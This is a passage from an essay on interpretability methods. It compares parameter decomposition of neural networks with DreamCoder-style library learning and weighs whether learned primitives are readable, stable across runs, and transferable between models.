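DreamCoder and its successors start with programs, but a trained network consists of numbers. Feature dictionaries learn their units from the network's activations. Each new entry is a direction chosen by training, so it doesn't have to abbreviate earlier entries the way a name in a DreamCoder library does. Parameter decomposition similarly learns its units from the network's parameters.

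Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, explain the aim with a network that knows the sky is blue. The parameters that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons and several layers. Together they should form one component of the network, which the network needs when the fact is relevant and which researchers could otherwise delete without any effect. The method looks for components with three properties:

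- **Faithfulness.** The components add up to the network's actual parameters.
- **Minimality.** Each input needs as few components as possible.
- **Simplicity.** Each component involves as few directions and layers as possible.

The first property is not enough to choose a decomposition, as a tiny example shows. Suppose part of a network copies two numbers, so that (*x*, *y*) goes in and (*x*, *y*) comes out. One decomposition has a component that copies *x* and another that copies *y*. A second decomposition has one component that outputs the average of the two numbers twice, and another that outputs half their difference, once with each sign:

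(*x*, *y*) = ((*x* + *y*)/2, (*x* + *y*)/2) + ((*x* − *y*)/2, (*y* − *x*)/2)

Both decompositions add up to the same parameters, but which one minimality selects depends on the training data, so the learned units depend on the data as well as on the network. If one of the two numbers is always zero in the training data, the first decomposition needs only one component for each input while the second needs both, so minimality selects the first. If the two numbers were always equal, it would select the second, because the difference would be zero.

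Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks with known mechanisms and recovered those mechanisms with only small errors. One network computed more functions than it had neurons, and the method found a component for each function. It also did this when the functions were spread over more than one layer.

#### From toy networks to a small language model

In this first version, every component was as large as the whole network, which made the method very expensive. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, call it impractical because of this cost and its sensitivity to training settings. Their replacement splits each of the network's matrices into smaller pieces:

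*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures the activation along one direction, *v*, and writes the result along another, *u*. A piece is necessary for an input if deleting it, wholly or partly, would change the output. The method tests this by weakening random combinations of the pieces it has labeled unnecessary and checking whether the output stays the same.

Text raises a further difficulty because a piece's importance can depend on context. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". The second "bank" probably matters more for what follows "manager", but a method that considers each piece and position in isolation may have to treat both uses of "bank" alike.

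In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a new version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This version chooses some deletions adversarially, by searching for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal does the most damage. Training started with 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. The model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position.

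Many of the pieces had recognisable roles. In the second layer's attention, one piece responded to the word "it" and another to forms of the verb "to be", and together they made attention heads connect the two in phrases such as "it is". Most of the attention pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues examined were spread over several heads.

They also tested whether each piece responds to a coherent category of text. They gave a language model several passages that activate a piece and one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. The pieces scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders once very weak activity was ignored. Changing selected pieces by hand also altered how the decomposed model predicted emotions. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* reports a smaller test of the same decomposition, in which adjusting only a piece labelled as specific to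 German gave better results than adjusting a broader selection.

#### How much the pieces leave out

When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the pieces the method marked as important, its prediction error rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model had reached that level after 8–12% of its training. They note that a feature dictionary for a single layer of GPT-4 recovered about 10% by the same measure, while their method replaced nearly every matrix in the model. The comparison is rough because the two models differ so much in size.

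The supposedly unnecessary pieces were not always safe to remove either. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the altered model's predictions still somewhat resembled the original's, but after 160 steps they were about 30 times further away in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search may not be desirable, but these results leave open the possibility that the decomposition missed some mechanisms or divided them wrongly.

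Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison with transcoders also depends on how each method is trained. When each was trained in its usual way, the parameter pieces reproduced the model's behaviour better than transcoders with the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the training objectives matched, although the parameter pieces still performed better when the test differed from the training. They nevertheless consider their approach "more-or-less ready" for larger models.

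Parameter decomposition learns its primitives, but researchers still choose the form they take. Each primitive must read one direction, *v*, and write one direction within a single matrix, and the primitives must combine by addition. Some primitives appeared to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activation along *v* was positive or negative. A mechanism that spans several matrices needs several primitives, and researchers have to work out which ones belong together.

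### Library learning on programs taken from networks

DreamCoder and its successors learned their libraries from programs written to solve tasks or draw objects, not from programs or circuits taken from a trained network. Two other methods come closest to doing that. Bushnaq and colleagues can group their parameter pieces into larger components by minimising description length, though they seldom needed to in their analyses. Huang and colleagues replaced operations in extracted D-RASP programs with primitives from a library, but they wrote that library themselves.

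Grouping pieces is different from learning a reusable name. If a network looks up the previous token in its first layer and again in its third, parameter decomposition gives two separate sets of pieces, because each piece belongs to one matrix. A library learner for D-RASP programs could define "previous token" once and use the name in both places, and in programs from other networks.

Huang and colleagues' extracted programs would be a natural place to try this, but their main results include only 17, and DreamCoder usually starts with at least 100 tasks. Many of the programs also contain tables of learned numbers, such as the sorting program's table for "slightly larger than". Another network could learn the same rule with slightly different numbers, and Stitch would find no matching text to name. Someone would first have to decide how close two tables must be to count as the same operation.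 Ellis and colleagues identify this kind of noise as a main challenge for program synthesis in general.

Hayes and colleagues collected more programs, written in Python for 1,664 attention heads, and these have fewer tables of this kind. But a language model wrote all of them, so a recurring fragment might reflect the model's coding habits instead of something the heads have in common. Researchers could check by asking the same model to write programs for artificial attention patterns. Any fragment that was equally common in both collections would be weak evidence about the heads.

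### The case for fixed primitives and for learned ones

Fixed primitives are easier to read, because a person who has learned what `select` and `aggregate` do can read any RASP program. They also make studies comparable. Because Huang and colleagues wrote the programs for ten networks in one language, they could tell that all ten had learned the same algorithm. Proofs about what a language can express, such as those for C-RASP, also require someone to define the language first.

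These advantages are a weaker argument against library learning than against other ways of learning primitives. Adding names to C-RASP would not affect any proof about which tasks it can express, because every name can be expanded into the original primitives. Two research groups with different libraries could also compare their programs by expanding both. For results that depend on program length, researchers would have to measure the expanded program. A dictionary entry or a parameter piece cannot be expanded this way, because it is a list of numbers that has meaning only within one network.

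The main argument for learning primitives is that researchers are bad at guessing which ones are needed. In the 1970s, for example, Roger Schank proposed about 11 primitives for describing any event, such as transferring possession of something or moving to a new place. In *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, Balogh (2026) applied a method based on DreamCoder to descriptions of everyday events and found that Schank's primitives could express only 10% of them. The learned library covered every event, and its most common terms were for changes in what people want or feel, which Schank had left out.

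The full coverage was guaranteed, because Balogh's four starting operations can already express any change. The terms for wants and feelings came from the format of the data. Balogh first converted each event into a fixed format with relations such as "wants" and "feels", and the method then named the most common ones. The researcher's guesses still affected the result, but through the data format instead of the choice of primitives. Something similar would happen with networks, because researchers choose the starting language, the texts they run through the model and the parts they try to explain.

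#### Would people be able to read them?

Grand and colleagues say that reading a DreamCoder library takes expertise in the subject and knowledge of lambda calculus, the notation it writes programs in. Still, there is evidence that compression can lead to concepts like those people use. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, asked people to describe 500 patterns of red squares on a 4×4 grid, and had DreamCoder write programs that draw them. When DreamCoder could learn a library, patterns with shorter English descriptions tended to have shorter programs. Without library learning, there was no significant correlation between the two lengths.

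This evidence comes from patterns that reflect what people find simple, because Kumar and colleagues produced them by repeatedly asking participants which colour would make a grid follow "a very simple rule". Training a network to predict text does not select for what people find simple, so the fragments that compress the network's mechanisms might be much less familiar.

Automatic labels help only partly. LILO's descriptions contained errors, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that their labelling method had missed the most obvious property of two attention pieces, which was that they respond just after the first token of a text. A reader can check a name in a program library against its definition, but has to judge a parameter piece's label by experiment.

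#### Would they be the same on every run?

Feature dictionaries change with the random seed, and learned libraries also vary between runs. Grand and colleagues gave the same search program the drawing libraries that DreamCoder had learned in three runs. The program solved 31% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Only the libraries differed, so some were more useful than others. Wong and colleagues found that what DreamCoder learned also depended heavily on the order of its training tasks.

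Two libraries may contain the same concepts under different names. One might define "consonant" directly, while the other might define it as "not a vowel". Researchers can test for this by expanding the definitions or running both libraries on the same inputs. Comparing parameter pieces is harder. Bushnaq and colleagues' method uses a fairly stable number of pieces, but two decompositions of the same size can still divide the network differently.

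#### Would they apply to other models?

A primitive written as code can be tried on any network. In Balogh's experiments, a library learned from one collection of events described another with less than one extra bit per event, although both collections had been converted into the same format. Parameter pieces cannot be transferred this way because each is part of one network's matrices, so researchers would have to show that a piece in one model does the same job as a piece in another.

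The nuts-and-bolts experiment suggests a way to test whether networks share a vocabulary. Researchers could learn a library from programs extracted from some networks and measure how much it shortens programs extracted from others. The second group should include networks with different architectures and training data, since networks trained in the same way might share structure that others lack. If the library shortened only the programs it was learned from, it would not be a general vocabulary.
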